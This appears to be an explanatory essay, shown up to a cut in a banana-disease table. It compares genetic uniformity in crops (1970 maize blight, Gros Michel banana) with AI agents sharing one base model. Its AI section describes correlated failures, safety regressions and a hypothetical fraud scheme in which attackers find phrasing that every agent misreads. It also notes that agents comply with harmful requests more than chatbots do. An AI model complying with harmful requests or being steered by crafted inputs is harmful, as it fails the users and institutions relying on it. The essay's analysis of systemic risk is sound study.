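# Crop epidemics and genetic uniformity as a comparison for populations of identical AI agents

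## What is genetic uniformity, and why compare it with AI?

A crop is genetically uniform when most of its plants carry the same genes, or at least the same versions of the genes that matter for some purpose. Modern farming depends on this uniformity, but it also played a part in three often-cited disasters: the southern corn leaf blight that struck American maize in 1970, the loss of the Gros Michel banana from world trade in the mid-twentieth century, and the potato blight behind the Irish famine of the 1840s. Computer scientists have used these disasters as warnings, first about software and more recently about artificial intelligence, where many products now run on a few models.

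### How a field comes to hold identical plants

The simplest way to get genetically identical plants is to grow them without sexual reproduction. A farmer who plants a piece of an old potato, or a shoot cut from the base of a banana plant, gets a new plant with the same genes as the old one, apart from occasional mutations. Such plants are clones. The American Phytopathological Society's *Illustrated Glossary of Plant Pathology* defines a clone as a population of cells or organisms with an identical genotype, or set of genes. A variety (or cultivar) is a form of a crop that people have bred and named. In potatoes and bananas, a variety is usually one clone, sometimes grown across a whole country. Popular accounts blur the difference between a variety and a species. EarthDate's *Yes we had no bananas* (2021), for example, calls the Irish Lumper potato and the Gros Michel banana "species",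 but each was one variety among many.

Maize grows from seed, and each seed normally gets a different mix of its two parents' genes. Breeders avoid this variation by creating inbred lines. They fertilise a plant with its own pollen and repeat this with its offspring for six or seven generations, until the two copies of nearly every gene match. The line's offspring are then nearly identical to their parents. Inbred maize is weak and yields poorly, but crossing two different inbred lines produces the vigorous hybrids that farmers buy. Each parent has only one version of each gene to pass on, so every hybrid seed receives the same combination, and the field is nearly as uniform as a field of clones. Growers buy fresh seed every year because the hybrid crop's own seed would mix the genes again and produce varied plants.

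There are good reasons to want uniform crops. Plants that ripen together at the same height are easier to harvest by machine, and millers and supermarkets get a predictable product. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993), a study by an American scientific advisory body, credits uniformity with substantial gains in the quantity and quality of harvests. It also observes that farmers generally do not worry about the risk until production suffers, because they count on plant breeders to have a replacement variety ready. Breeders in rich countries often have one, but in many poorer countries the breeding and seed programmes are small or missing.

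### Pathogens, races and resistance genes

A pathogen is an organism that causes disease. The maize and banana pathogens were fungi, and the potato pathogen was a fungus-like organism from a separate branch of life. Subgroups of one pathogen species can look alike under the microscope but differ in which plants they can attack. Plant pathologists call these subgroups races, which APS distinguishes by virulence, symptoms or range of hosts rather than by shape.

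A resistance gene lets a plant recognise and stop certain races of a pathogen. Often, each resistance gene matches a single gene in the pathogen. In flax, breeders identified 29 separate resistance factors, and the textbook chapter *Genetic variation in pathogens and their hosts* reports that each has a counterpart in the flax rust fungus. The plant's gene detects the product of the matching fungal gene. When the fungus carries that gene, the plant reacts, usually by killing its own cells around the infection, and the fungus stops spreading. If a mutation has altered or removed the fungal gene, the plant fails to detect the fungus, which continues to grow.

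Resistance can fail suddenly in a plant that has not changed, because natural selection can favour a new race of the pathogen that escapes the plant's resistance gene. The gene still works against the old races. *R (Resistance)-gene mediated host resistance* (2023), a set of teaching slides, explains that a single major gene can give complete protection against a specific race, but new races may overcome it quickly, while resistance that rests on many genes of small effect is only partial but tends to last longer. Breeders can also stack several major genes in one variety. Certain combinations protected wheat against stem rust for longer than single genes had, and by 1993 the United States had gone more than three decades without a widespread stem rust epidemic.

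An epidemic requires a susceptible host, a virulent pathogen and an environment that favours disease. These three conditions form the "disease triangle", a basic concept in plant pathology, and *The Disease Triangle* (Francl, 2001) explains that disease does not occur if any one of them is missing. Weather matters so much because plants cannot move away from bad conditions and because fungi depend heavily on their surroundings. Plants also lack the sophisticated immune system of mammals, so they depend more on the genes they have. The conditions must also persist, since infection and symptoms take time to develop. All three were present in 1970. Worth's *The next pandemic could strike crops not people* reports that an unusually warm, wet spring that year favoured the blight fungus in a country full of susceptible maize.

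Genetic uniformity directly affects only one part of that triangle, the host. It may help a pathogen in other ways, but it does not produce the fungus or the rain.

### Uniformity is not the same as vulnerability

The 1970 epidemic prompted a 1972 report on the genetic vulnerability of other major crops. Two decades later, the National Research Council complained that people were using the term "genetic vulnerability" to stir up fears of disaster without defining it. The Council defined it as the condition of a crop whose genetic make-up leaves it uniformly susceptible to a pest, pathogen or environmental hazard, creating the potential for disaster.

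The risk grows with how uniform the crop is in the trait that controls susceptibility, and with the area that farmers plant with the susceptible variety. If the hazard is a pest or pathogen, the risk also rises when it spreads easily and when conditions help it multiply.

The uniformity factor refers to uniformity *for the trait that controls susceptibility*, a qualification that most retellings omit. Two varieties with almost all their genes in common can still differ in the one that determines whether a fungus kills them, and two otherwise very different varieties can share it. The council says that genetic uniformity "does not, by itself, make a crop vulnerable", and that farmers, processors and consumers rightly want it for many traits.

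Its counterexample is the American chestnut, a wild forest tree that reproduced by seed and was genetically varied. A fungus, *Cryphonectria parasitica*, still virtually destroyed the species, because nearly all the trees lacked an effective defence against it. They had a shared susceptibility, meaning the same weakness to the same cause.

Genetic uniformity makes the share of plants susceptible to a new disease less predictable without changing the average. Suppose that any given genotype has a one-in-ten chance of being susceptible. If a country plants a single clone, there is a one-in-ten chance that every plant is susceptible and a nine-in-ten chance that none is. If it plants a thousand unrelated genotypes in equal shares, about a tenth of its plants will almost certainly be susceptible. This calculation leaves out spread from plant to plant, which matters because a susceptible plant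 with resistant neighbours may escape infection. It also assumes that each genotype's susceptibility is independent of the others', which was not true of the chestnuts.

The council calls cases like the chestnut unusual. More commonly, it says, similar varieties that depend on the same resistance gene cover large areas season after season. It describes this reliance on a single source of resistance as "arguably, the crux of the problem". This claim is narrower than saying that monoculture is dangerous, and it suggests a more limited remedy, since breeders can add resistance genes from other sources without giving up a crop that ripens all at once.

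The danger is harder to measure than to define. An assessor needs to know how much land each variety occupies, how the pathogens are changing, and how alike the varieties are in the genes that matter. Information on genetic similarity was scarce in 1993. One of the few thorough studies traced the ancestry of rice through 27 breeding programmes over 20 years and found a worrying similarity among improved varieties across Asia. Guarino (2026), in *Joining the dots on food plant diversity*, describes a new review by the crop scientist Colin Khoury and colleagues, which still finds surprisingly little systematic evidence on how vulnerable increasing uniformity has made today's farming. Comparisons between crops and AI therefore rely on incomplete evidence about crops.

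### Many agents, one model

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Running the model means loading the weights into a computer and calculating with them. Because a file can be copied exactly, a thousand running copies of one model have identical weights. In that respect, they are more alike than a thousand banana plants, which pick up mutations.

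In this comparison, a base model is a trained model on which many different products run. Researchers also call it a foundation model, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes as a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks by further training (fine-tuning) or written instructions (prompting). An agent is a running copy of the model that takes actions as well as producing text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that interacts with an environment through observation and action, often to achieve a goal. In practice, a developer builds an agent by adding software that gives a language model tools (such as a web browser or a payments system), a memory, and a way to exchange messages. A bank's compliance agent and a shop's refund agent may have different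 names, instructions and tools but use the same model weights to make decisions.

The market has moved a long way in this direction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Almost all of them relied on one of three families of models (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini), and the main exceptions came from Chinese developers with their own models. Nine of the 30 let customers choose between suppliers. Each family contains several models and versions, so agents that share a family are not necessarily identical, but the market is still concentrated. Staufer and colleagues warn of single points of failure through price changes, service outages and safety regressions. Price changes and outages are supplier problems, more like a seed merchant closing than a crop disease. A safety regression,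 in which a new version of a model behaves worse than the old one in every product that uses it, is much more like a shared susceptibility to disease.

An agent's behavior depends on its surroundings as well as its weights, much as a cloned plant's growth depends on soil and weather as well as its genes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying models running as chatbots. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so the result is a close relative of the original model rather than a copy.

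### The comparison as its users make it

The comparison usually likens a widely used model to a widely planted crop variety, and an input or situation that the model handles badly to a pathogen. When that input or situation arises, every agent on the model fails together, as every plant of a susceptible variety does when the pathogen arrives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) traces the idea from agriculture to computer security, where it became a mainstay, and then to worries about hiring and lending. The paper's own theory concerns the harm that a shared algorithm can do even in normal times.

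Gradient Institute, an AI research organisation in Australia, applies the comparison directly to AI agents. Its *Scaling Sameness* writes of "the problem with shared DNA" and argues that agreement among copies of a model is poor evidence that they are right. An earlier report from the institute, by Reid and colleagues, gives an invented example in which a company uses five specialised agents to detect fraud, all fine-tuned from one base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model consistently misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and because they agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate.

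*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that a monoculture is dangerous because its members share a weakness, whether or not any one of them is especially weak. The National Research Council drew nearly the same distinction. The paper adds that different models can still have the same vulnerabilities, much as genetically diverse American chestnuts were nearly all susceptible to the same blight. Buying models from several suppliers therefore may not remove the danger.

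The comparison sounds more certain than the evidence from real deployments warrants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that agents with the same base model or tools may fail together, but describes the empirical evidence for such failures in deployed systems as limited.

A fair test of the comparison starts with the history, because the famous crop disasters are weaker warnings about uniformity if poverty, trade or the weather did most of the damage. It must also establish whether copies of a model still fail on the same inputs when their instructions and tools differ, and whether different models fail independently. Similarity between models is itself hard to measure. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of it can almost disappear, depending on what the analyst assumes independence looks like and which models and test questions are included.

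The two cases also differ in how failure spreads. A blight multiplies in one plant and moves to the next, whereas nothing passes between the five fraud detectors; the same trick reaches each of them separately. Can failures also spread from agent to agent, and if so, does sharing a model make that easier? The cases may differ most in repair, since a breeder needs years to produce a new variety and a developer can change a model much faster, though the replacement may be just as uniform. Farmers chose uniform crops because they were profitable. Firms that standardise on one model have similar reasons, so they need to know how much diversity would cost and how much protection it would provide.

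## What happened to American maize in 1970?

In 1970 a new race of the familiar fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread from Florida to Canada in about six months and cut the American maize yield by roughly 15%. Farmers had planted hybrids with many different parents, but most of those hybrids shared one component, which breeders called Texas cytoplasm. The new race devastated plants that had it.

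### Why seed companies wanted sterile plants

A maize plant has both male and female parts: the tassel at the top sheds pollen, and the silks on the ears lower down catch it. To make hybrid seed, a company plants two inbred lines side by side and harvests seed from only one of them, the seed parent. The seed parent must receive pollen only from the other line, or some of the seed will grow into weak inbred maize. Companies used to ensure this by sending crews through the seed fields in summer to pull the tassel off every seed parent by hand. This work, called detasselling, took a great deal of labour.

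Plants that make no working pollen need no detasselling. In maize, this sterility can come from the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. The cytoplasm contains the mitochondria, which have a small amount of their own DNA. A maize plant inherits its mitochondria from the egg and not from the pollen, so a sterile seed parent passes the trait to all its offspring. Without a remedy, the farmer's crop would be sterile too and produce no grain. Breeders therefore used restorer genes, which are in the nucleus and cancel the sterility. *A New and Unified Nomenclature for Male Fertility Restorer (RF) Proteins* explains that the pollen parent supplies the restorer gene, so the hybrid can set seed.

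Several sources of sterile cytoplasm existed, and the seed industry settled on one from Texas. In the mid-1930s P. C. Mangelsdorf, a breeder at the Texas Agricultural Experiment Station, had found male-sterile plants in a variety called Mexican June and in two varieties derived from it. *Cytoplasmic sterility in corn*, an early research note, compares the Texas source with one from Brazil and one from the US Department of Agriculture, all in the same inbred lines. The Texas plants seemed the most completely sterile. They also stayed sterile in hot weather, and Shike gives this as the reason for their popularity in *When the Corn Died*.

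To convert an inbred line, a breeder pollinated a Texas plant with that line, then pollinated the offspring with the same line again, repeating this for several generations. Each cross halved the nuclear genes that remained from the Texas plant, but the cytoplasm never changed because it came only from the mother. The final plant had Texas mitochondria and almost all the nuclear genes of the chosen inbred. Companies could convert any inbred this way, but they also had to keep its ordinary, fertile version, since a sterile line cannot pollinate itself.

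By 1970 most American maize had the same cytoplasm. Bauer puts the share at 85 to 90% in *The Corn Blight Problem*. In *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President*, Doyle (2001) quotes the plant pathologist J. Artie Browning's figure of 46 million acres, which works out at 80% of the land farmers harvested for grain.

In the spring of 1970, before the blight reached the main maize states, the University of Illinois plant pathologist Art Hooker described how uniform the crop had become. Breeders were using many different inbred lines, he wrote, so the hybrids varied genetically, but "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform". The National Academy of Sciences later wrote that the plants had become, "in one sense", as alike as identical twins. Their nuclear genes still varied, but that variation gave almost no protection against the blight. This part of the story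 is the most relevant to AI agents that share a base model.

### How one gene caused both sterility and susceptibility

The sterility depends on a mitochondrial gene called T-*urf13*. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* (Arun, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2011) describes how the gene arose by accident when pieces of two existing mitochondrial genes joined. About 88% of its sequence comes from DNA that does not normally code for any protein, but the new gene codes for a small protein called URF13, which lodges in the inner membrane of the mitochondrion. A mitochondrion makes the cell's fuel by pumping hydrogen ions across that membrane and using the energy of their return flow, so a leak there can seriously disrupt fuel production.

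In most of the plant, URF13 does no obvious harm by itself. In the anthers, which make pollen, mitochondria degenerate in the tissue around the developing pollen. Arun and colleagues wrote that nobody had established exactly how URF13 causes this. One hypothesis was that young anthers produce a substance that acts on the protein much as the fungal toxin does. Another was that URF13 impairs mitochondria throughout the plant and that the anthers are affected most. They put the gene into tobacco plants, with a genetic switch that turned it on only in the anthers. They expected many sterile plants but found only one among about 30. More recently, *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* (2026) attributed the sterility to a toxic effect of URF13 that is separate from its effect when the fungal toxin is present.

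Biologists understand the susceptibility better:

1. Race T of the fungus grows on a maize leaf and releases a compound called T-toxin.
2. The toxin enters the plant's cells and binds to URF13 in the mitochondrial membrane.
3. The protein, once bound, forms pores, and hydrogen and calcium ions leak through them.
4. The mitochondria stop making fuel, the cells die, and the fungus spreads through the dead tissue.

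Plants with normal cytoplasm lack URF13, so the toxin has nothing to bind to. The insecticide methomyl is chemically unlike the toxin but damages Texas-cytoplasm plants in the same way.

Breeders could not simply keep the sterility and remove the susceptibility. When researchers grew new plants from cultured cells of Texas-cytoplasm maize, some produced pollen again, but these had also lost their sensitivity to the toxin. *A five-base-pair insertion is associated with mutation to male fertility* links both changes to the insertion of five base pairs of DNA. The restorer genes did not help either, because they gave the farmer's crop its pollen back but left the Texas cytoplasm in every cell.

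Texas-cytoplasm maize had gained a new target for fungi to attack, though for years no fungus in American fields was known to exploit it. This differs from the usual failure of a resistance gene, in which the plant loses a defence because a new race of the pathogen escapes detection.

Race T was a form of *Helminthosporium maydis*, a fungus now called *Bipolaris maydis* or *Cochliobolus heterostrophus*. The older form, race O, did little damage in the United States. Crop Protection Network's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight of Corn* (2019) notes that race O normally attacks only the leaves, while race T also attacks the stalks, husks, ears and cobs, and so can destroy the grain.

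The genetic change behind the epidemic was much bigger than the unforeseen mutation that the secretary of agriculture described to President Nixon in September 1970. Haridas, González and colleagues (2023), in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, compared the genomes of the two races and found that race T has about a million extra units of DNA, which include the ten known genes for making the toxin. Race O and more than 50 related species have none of these genes, though a few unrelated fungi have most of them. Strains of race T from distant places have the genes in the same arrangement, so the race probably arose only once. Haridas and colleagues could not determine where the extra DNA came from or when the race arose. Race T may therefore be older than Texas cytoplasm and have stayed rare until farmers planted millions of acres on which it had an advantage.

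### Early signs in the Philippines and Wisconsin

The first trouble came in the Philippines. According to Doyle, two plant breeders there reported in 1962 and 1965 that *H. maydis* had badly damaged some of their hybrid lines, beginning as early as 1957. The inbred parents of these lines came from the United States and contained Texas cytoplasm. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, dates the discovery of the new form of the fungus to 1961. Neither of the breeders' reports predicted an epidemic, though later accounts often treat them as a warning.

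American scientists did look into the damage in the Philippines. Donald Duvick of Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest hybrid maize company, replied in 1965 that nobody in the United States had noticed any difference between Texas and normal cytoplasm. He suggested that the Philippine plants were simply less vigorous and that the local environment made this worse. In 1963, Hooker and his colleagues had exposed Texas and normal versions of the same inbred lines that suffered in the Philippines to the fungus in Illinois. They saw no difference and did not publish the result. It was the right comparison, but their fungus was not race T, so the plants were never exposed to the toxin.

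Better evidence came from a different fungus, later named *Phyllosticta maydis*, which causes yellow leaf blight. Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist at the University of Wisconsin, isolated it in the autumn of 1967 from sickly maize on a seed producer's land. The spring of 1968 was cool and wet, and the disease became common. In seed fields, where the two parent lines grew next to each other, Worf noticed that the Texas-cytoplasm seed parents were badly blighted while the pollen parents were nearly healthy. He and his colleague Deane Arny then planted pairs of inbreds that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm, and found that the Texas versions were susceptible and the normal versions were resistant. Researchers later found that this fungus also makes a toxin that acts on URF13.

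In UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), Worf recalls presenting the results to a meeting of seed producers in the autumn of 1968. He suggested that they go back to normal cytoplasm for seed intended for vulnerable sites. A man at the back, who turned out to be the trade's chief distributor of inbred seed, stood up and asked, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Worf wrote this account of the meeting from memory in 2020, but he and Arny had published the experiment in 1970.

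Doyle reports that Funk Brothers, an Illinois seed company, noticed as early as 1968 that the popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable to insects and mild blights, and moved its production back to an older type of hybrid. That summer, ears rotted on the plant at a few seed farms in Illinois and Iowa, which scientists took for a mixture of two known diseases. In 1969 the problem returned in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa, and this time observers recognised that Texas-cytoplasm plants were unusually susceptible. Hooker's group isolated race T from an Illinois field that September, by which time the seed for 1970 was already in storage.

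### The spread of 1970

The first report of the blight in 1970 came in February from near Belle Glade in southern Florida. By the middle of June the blight covered all of Florida and most of Mississippi and had reached coastal Texas. The fungus could start reproducing within sixty hours of landing on a plant and produced a new generation about every ten days. Moist winds carried huge numbers of spores north, first to Kentucky, Tennessee and eastern Missouri, and then into the Corn Belt, the midwestern states that grew most of the country's maize. By late August the disease was in Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario.

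Corn Belt farmers had planted months earlier and could do little. Phil Specht, who was working a 900-acre farm in Iowa, told Heistad (*Crop seeds, part 1*, 1984) that a neighbour pulled up one Sunday afternoon in August, told him to get in the truck and said "the corn is dying". They drove all over the township, stopping at field after field.

In a few places farmers could see the difference that cytoplasm made. Terry Williams, then a new research scientist at Pioneer, had given his father enough seed to plant 15 acres in Indiana with a new hybrid that the company had not yet converted to Texas cytoplasm. Williams told Shike that the field stood out so much that farmers drove in to ask what his father had done differently. This was one field of one hybrid, and its nuclear genes might also have helped, but the result agrees with the results from the paired inbreds in Wisconsin.

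On 1 August the Department of Agriculture was still predicting a record crop of 4.7 billion bushels. After newspapers reported the blight in Iowa, traders in Chicago exchanged 193 million bushels in a single day, the highest total in the exchange's 122-year history. Some were relying on estimates that half the national crop would be lost. The weather then improved in parts of the Corn Belt. In the west, drought had already held the blight back, even though farmers across the country were growing maize with the same susceptible cytoplasm.

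### How much the blight cost

The official yields are in USDA's *Field Crops Estimates by States 1969-74* (1977). They show how unevenly the losses fell.

| Bushels of grain per acre | 1969 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 85.9 | 72.4 | 88.1 | 97.0 |
| South Carolina | 50 | 27 | 54 | 65 |
| Kentucky | 77 | 50 | 77 | 86 |
| Illinois | 102 | 74 | 106 | 110 |
| Indiana | 100 | 76 | 101 | 104 |
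| Iowa | 99 | 86 | 102 | 116 |
| Nebraska | 94 | 76 | 85 | 104 |
| Michigan | 78 | 81 | 69 | 83 |
| Texas | 44 | 62 | 80 | 86 |

The national yield fell by 16% from 1969 to 1970, but total production fell by only 11% because farmers harvested about 5% more land. Bauer estimates a shortfall of about 700 million bushels, or 15%, against the season's original forecast of 4.8 billion. At that season's average farm price of about $1.33 a bushel, the missing grain was worth a little over $900 million, which fits the usual figure of about $1 billion. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) puts the loss at about $8 billion in today's money. Higher estimates are hard to reconcile with the official yields. Shike gives 25% of the crop, and Doyle gives 1.02 billion bushels, which does not match Doyle's own figure of 15%.

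Part of the 15% loss probably came from drought, which is a more likely cause than blight for the sharp drops in Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota. If American farmers had matched their 1969 yields on the land they harvested in 1970, they would have had roughly 775 million more bushels. Those three states account for about 140 million bushels of that shortfall, and Illinois and Indiana account for about half of it. The comparison with 1969 also probably misses some of the blight's damage, because yields were rising quickly in these years and Hooker noted that the northern states had unusually good weather in 1970. Without the blight, the country would probably have beaten its 1969 yield. Nobody has separated these effects precisely, but a loss somewhere near 15% is a reasonable estimate.

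Some people doubt that the episode deserves its fame. *Blight is right*, a blog post on crop diversity, responds to a commenter who once showed an audience about 70 years of American maize yields, with the dates removed, and asked them to pick out the blight year. Nobody could. The official figures partly support him, because the national yield in 1974, two years after race T stopped being a problem, was 71.9 bushels an acre, slightly lower than in 1970. The post argues that 1970 does stand out once the rising trend is removed, and that the worse years it examines, 1988 and 1993, were years of drought and flood. It also claims that the weather in 1970 was fine, but this was not true of the western Corn Belt. The commenter is right that the national loss in 1970 was within the range that bad weather can cause. Some local losses were much larger. The yield fell by almost half in South Carolina,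 and Williams remembered harvests of 10 to 15 bushels an acre on poorly drained fields.

Americans did not go hungry. Most of the maize went to livestock, the country had reserves from earlier years, and farmers could feed their animals other grains. The biologist H. Garrison Wilkes pointed out that the same failure would have been a disaster in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from maize.

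### How researchers found the cause and companies changed the seed

Hooker and his Illinois colleagues Dave Smith and Sung Lim ran their main experiments in April 1970, using the race they had isolated the previous autumn. They showed that Texas cytoplasm made the plants susceptible, which immediately suggested the remedy. Pataky (2020), in *The Corn Blight of 1970*, stresses that the team finished this work while the epidemic was still spreading. Hooker's paper on the new race came out in August, the month of the panic in Chicago.

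Seed companies didn't need to breed a new variety. They still had the ordinary versions of their inbred lines, so they could plant those as seed parents and hire people to pull the tassels off again. But growing the new seed would take a season, and the seed fields of 1970 were full of Texas cytoplasm and blight. Some companies grew an extra crop over the winter in Hawaii, Mexico and Argentina. Even so, Doyle reports that by spring there was enough new resistant seed for only about 23% of the 1971 crop. Shike's figure, which includes partly resistant seed, is about half.

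Companies sent much of the resistant seed to the South, hoping to stop the blight from spreading north, and sold susceptible seed in the drier and cooler states that had escaped the worst of the blight in 1970. Many midwestern farmers got a blend of the two. Some farmers planted grain saved from their own hybrid crop. Resistant seed sold on a black market at two or three times the normal price, and thieves hijacked at least one truckload.

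The 1971 harvest set a record. Bauer, who had detailed field observations from a government programme that tracked the blight that summer, credited mostly the weather rather than the new seed. The fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared earlier than in 1970. By late August, more than half of the acreage in the survey area had slight or mild infections. But a warm, dry spring had let farmers plant ten days to two weeks early, and cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August slowed the fungus while the ears filled. Only about 5% of the acreage was severely infected. Bauer thought that a warmer, more humid summer would have brought more blight.

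By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone, and the yield was 10% above the previous record. Teenagers in the United States went back to pulling tassels in the summer. Companies in other countries kept using Texas cytoplasm for longer. *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens* describes a 1974 outbreak in South Africa, after which breeders there also withdrew the cytoplasm.

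### Was it a blunder or bad luck?

The standard account blames seed producers for the epidemic. Bruns attributes it to over-reliance on Texas cytoplasm and concludes that the seed business should never again narrow a crop's genetics so far. Balint-Kurti and Pataky object that textbooks have for half a century treated the episode as a catastrophic mistake by breeders who did not understand genetic uniformity. They call the epidemic a "particularly unfortunate, unusual, and unlucky" consequence of a technique that made seed production more efficient, and they present the quick recovery as a success for public research.

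For most of the 1960s, seed companies seem to have had little reason to expect that Texas cytoplasm would make maize vulnerable to disease. Plant pathologists thought that nuclear genes determined disease resistance, and Hooker later called the cytoplasm's role "most unusual". Companies had also grown maize with Texas cytoplasm on a large scale for years without trouble. When a report of trouble did arrive, a leading scientist tested plants with this cytoplasm and found nothing. He could not have found anything without race T, the fungal strain that attacks these plants, and nobody in the United States is known to have had it then.

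The defence is weaker for 1968 and 1969. After the Wisconsin trial, scientists had direct evidence that Texas cytoplasm could make maize susceptible to a fungus, which should have made the Philippine reports look less like a local oddity. The seed that farmers planted in 1970 was grown in 1969, so a warning in the autumn of 1968 came early enough for companies to change at least part of it, as Funk Brothers did. Hooker discovered race T in September 1969, which was too late, and he said in 1971 that the companies had not known in time to alter that season's seed. That may be true of race T, but the cytoplasm itself had come under suspicion a year earlier.

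It would be unfair to make too much of Worf's meeting, because his evidence concerned another disease, which did most harm in cool, wet conditions, and he asked for normal cytoplasm only on vulnerable sites. Even if every company at the meeting had agreed, most of the crop would still have been susceptible in 1970. A group of Iowa farmers later sued some sixty seed companies, alleging that the companies had known of the danger before 1969 and perhaps as early as 1962. The state's supreme court dismissed the case as an improper class action. The individual suits that followed ended with some farmers recovering court costs, so they did little to establish what each company had known.

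The main witnesses also had something at stake. Hooker's own unpublished test had failed to confirm the Philippine reports, and he helped write the National Academy's 1972 study, which played them down. Pataky worked in the tradition of maize pathology at Hooker's university department, and Doyle was campaigning against concentration in the seed industry.

A narrower criticism still holds. The companies could not have foreseen T-toxin, but they could see that nearly the whole crop was coming to depend on one cytoplasm. They had alternatives, including other sources of sterility, which seemed somewhat less reliable, and detasselling, which cost more. Keeping a third or a half of the crop on those alternatives would have been a modest expense for the industry as a whole, but any single company that used them would have had to sell more expensive seed than its competitors to protect against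 a disease that nobody had yet identified.

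## Why did the Gros Michel banana vanish from world trade?

The Gros Michel was the standard export banana until the mid-twentieth century, when Panama disease, or Fusarium wilt, made it too costly to grow on large plantations. The disease, caused by a soil fungus, took about seventy years to drive the Gros Michel out of the trade, whereas southern corn leaf blight crossed the United States in one season. The largest banana company began searching for resistant varieties in the early 1920s and found good ones, but did not switch until 1962. It then planted another group of clones, the Cavendish bananas, which a different race of the fungus is now killing.

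### How the trade came to depend on one clone

Wild bananas are full of hard seeds. *Worse Comes to Worst* (Ordonez, Seidl and colleagues, 2015) traces most edible varieties to crosses within and between two wild species, from which people selected plants with seedless fruit. Many of these plants, including the Gros Michel, have three sets of chromosomes instead of the usual two. A plant has to divide its chromosomes evenly to make working eggs and pollen, and three sets do not divide evenly, so these bananas almost never produce seed. That makes the fruit, which develops without fertilisation, pleasant to eat, but it also makes the plant very hard to breed. Growers multiply the plants from suckers, the shoots that come up from the underground stem.

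The Gros Michel came from Southeast Asia. The French naturalist Nicolas Baudin took it to Martinique, and in 1835 Jean François Pouyat took it from there to Jamaica. Smallholders in Jamaica adopted it and from the 1870s sold their fruit to an American shipper. In 1883 one Jamaican parish had 2,883 export growers, all with less than four hectares. In Costa Rica the railway builder Minor Keith planted bananas along his tracks. His lands became part of the United Fruit Company in 1899, which soon had a near-monopoly.

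*Panama Disease* (Ploetz, 2005) describes the Gros Michel as in many ways an ideal export banana. Its bunches were huge, the fruit was large and tasty, and it resisted bruising so well that companies could ship whole bunches without packing them. Workers moved the bunches straight from railway wagons to steamships, and shopkeepers left the fruit on the stem until a customer bought it. American dealers learned how to ripen this one variety, and the plantations, ships and warehouses all came to depend on its thick skin.

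### How the fungus kills a plant and stays in the soil

The fungus is *Fusarium oxysporum* f. sp. *cubense*. "F. sp." means "special form", a label for strains that attack one group of related plants. The strains that attacked the Gros Michel belong to race 1.

*The Epidemiology of Fusarium Wilt of Banana* (Pegg, Coates and colleagues, 2019) describes how an infection develops. Resting spores in the soil germinate when a nearby root leaks nutrients. The fungus enters through the tips of small side roots and reaches the xylem, the vessels that carry water up the plant. Most infections stop in the roots. By one estimate, only about one infected root in twenty passes the fungus on to the underground stem, but a banana plant has a great many roots. In the mature vessels, the fungus makes spores that float upwards with the water until they reach a cross-wall, where they germinate, grow through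 and release more spores. In one case, the fungus climbed to the top of a 12-metre plant in less than two weeks.

The plant defends itself by plugging its vessels with gels and with outgrowths from neighbouring cells. Resistant bananas do this while the fungus is still in the roots, and trap it there. In a susceptible plant, the fungus has already spread by the time the vessels close, and the blockage mostly cuts off the plant's water. The oldest leaves turn yellow first, then the younger ones, and the plant wilts and dies.

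A banana plant can look healthy for two to six months after its roots become infected, and infected suckers can look healthy for up to two years. On one diseased plantation in Taiwan, 30 to 40% of the suckers without symptoms carried the fungus. Pegg and colleagues consider infected planting material without symptoms probably the most effective means of spreading the disease within and between countries. Besides giving every plant the same susceptibility, cloning therefore carried the fungus to new plantations inside the planting material.

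The fungus also travels in floodwater and irrigation water, and in soil on boots and vehicles. One machete that had cut through an infected plant carried 3,000 living spores. Within a plantation, the fungus passes between neighbouring plants whose roots overlap.

When an infected plant rots, it releases thick-walled resting spores into the ground. The fungus can also live on plant debris and inside the roots of weeds that show no symptoms. *Transgenic Cavendish bananas with resistance to Fusarium wilt tropical race 4* reports that the fungus can survive in soil for more than 40 years. No chemical treatment works well enough to manage the disease, and soaking a whole plantation in fungicide would mean treating over 9,000 cubic metres of soil per hectare.

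American maize yields recovered within a year of the maize epidemic, but a banana company that dug up every sick plant and replanted with clean Gros Michel would soon have lost the new plants as well. The comparison with AI has to allow for this kind of lasting damage, because the cause of a failure may remain after a developer has replaced the agents that failed. For example, a web page written to mislead an agent stays online until somebody takes it down.

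### Seventy years of moving to new land

The losses built up slowly and moved from one district to another.

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1874 | Queensland, Australia | Joseph Bancroft, a doctor, finds the first recorded cases near Brisbane |
| 1890 | Costa Rica and Panama | The disease appears on Gros Michel plantations |
| By 1910 | Costa Rica and Panama | Growers have abandoned about 8,000 hectares in each country |
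| Late 1920s | Panama, Atlantic coast | Banana production ends |
| 1940–1948 | Ulúa Valley, Honduras | The disease destroys 450 to 850 hectares a year |
| 1949–1960 | Ulúa Valley, Honduras | The disease destroys more than 1,600 hectares a year |
| 1956 | Quepos, Costa Rica | Exports end from a division that once grew over 5,400 hectares |
| 1964 | Tiquisate, Guatemala | United Fruit closes the division |

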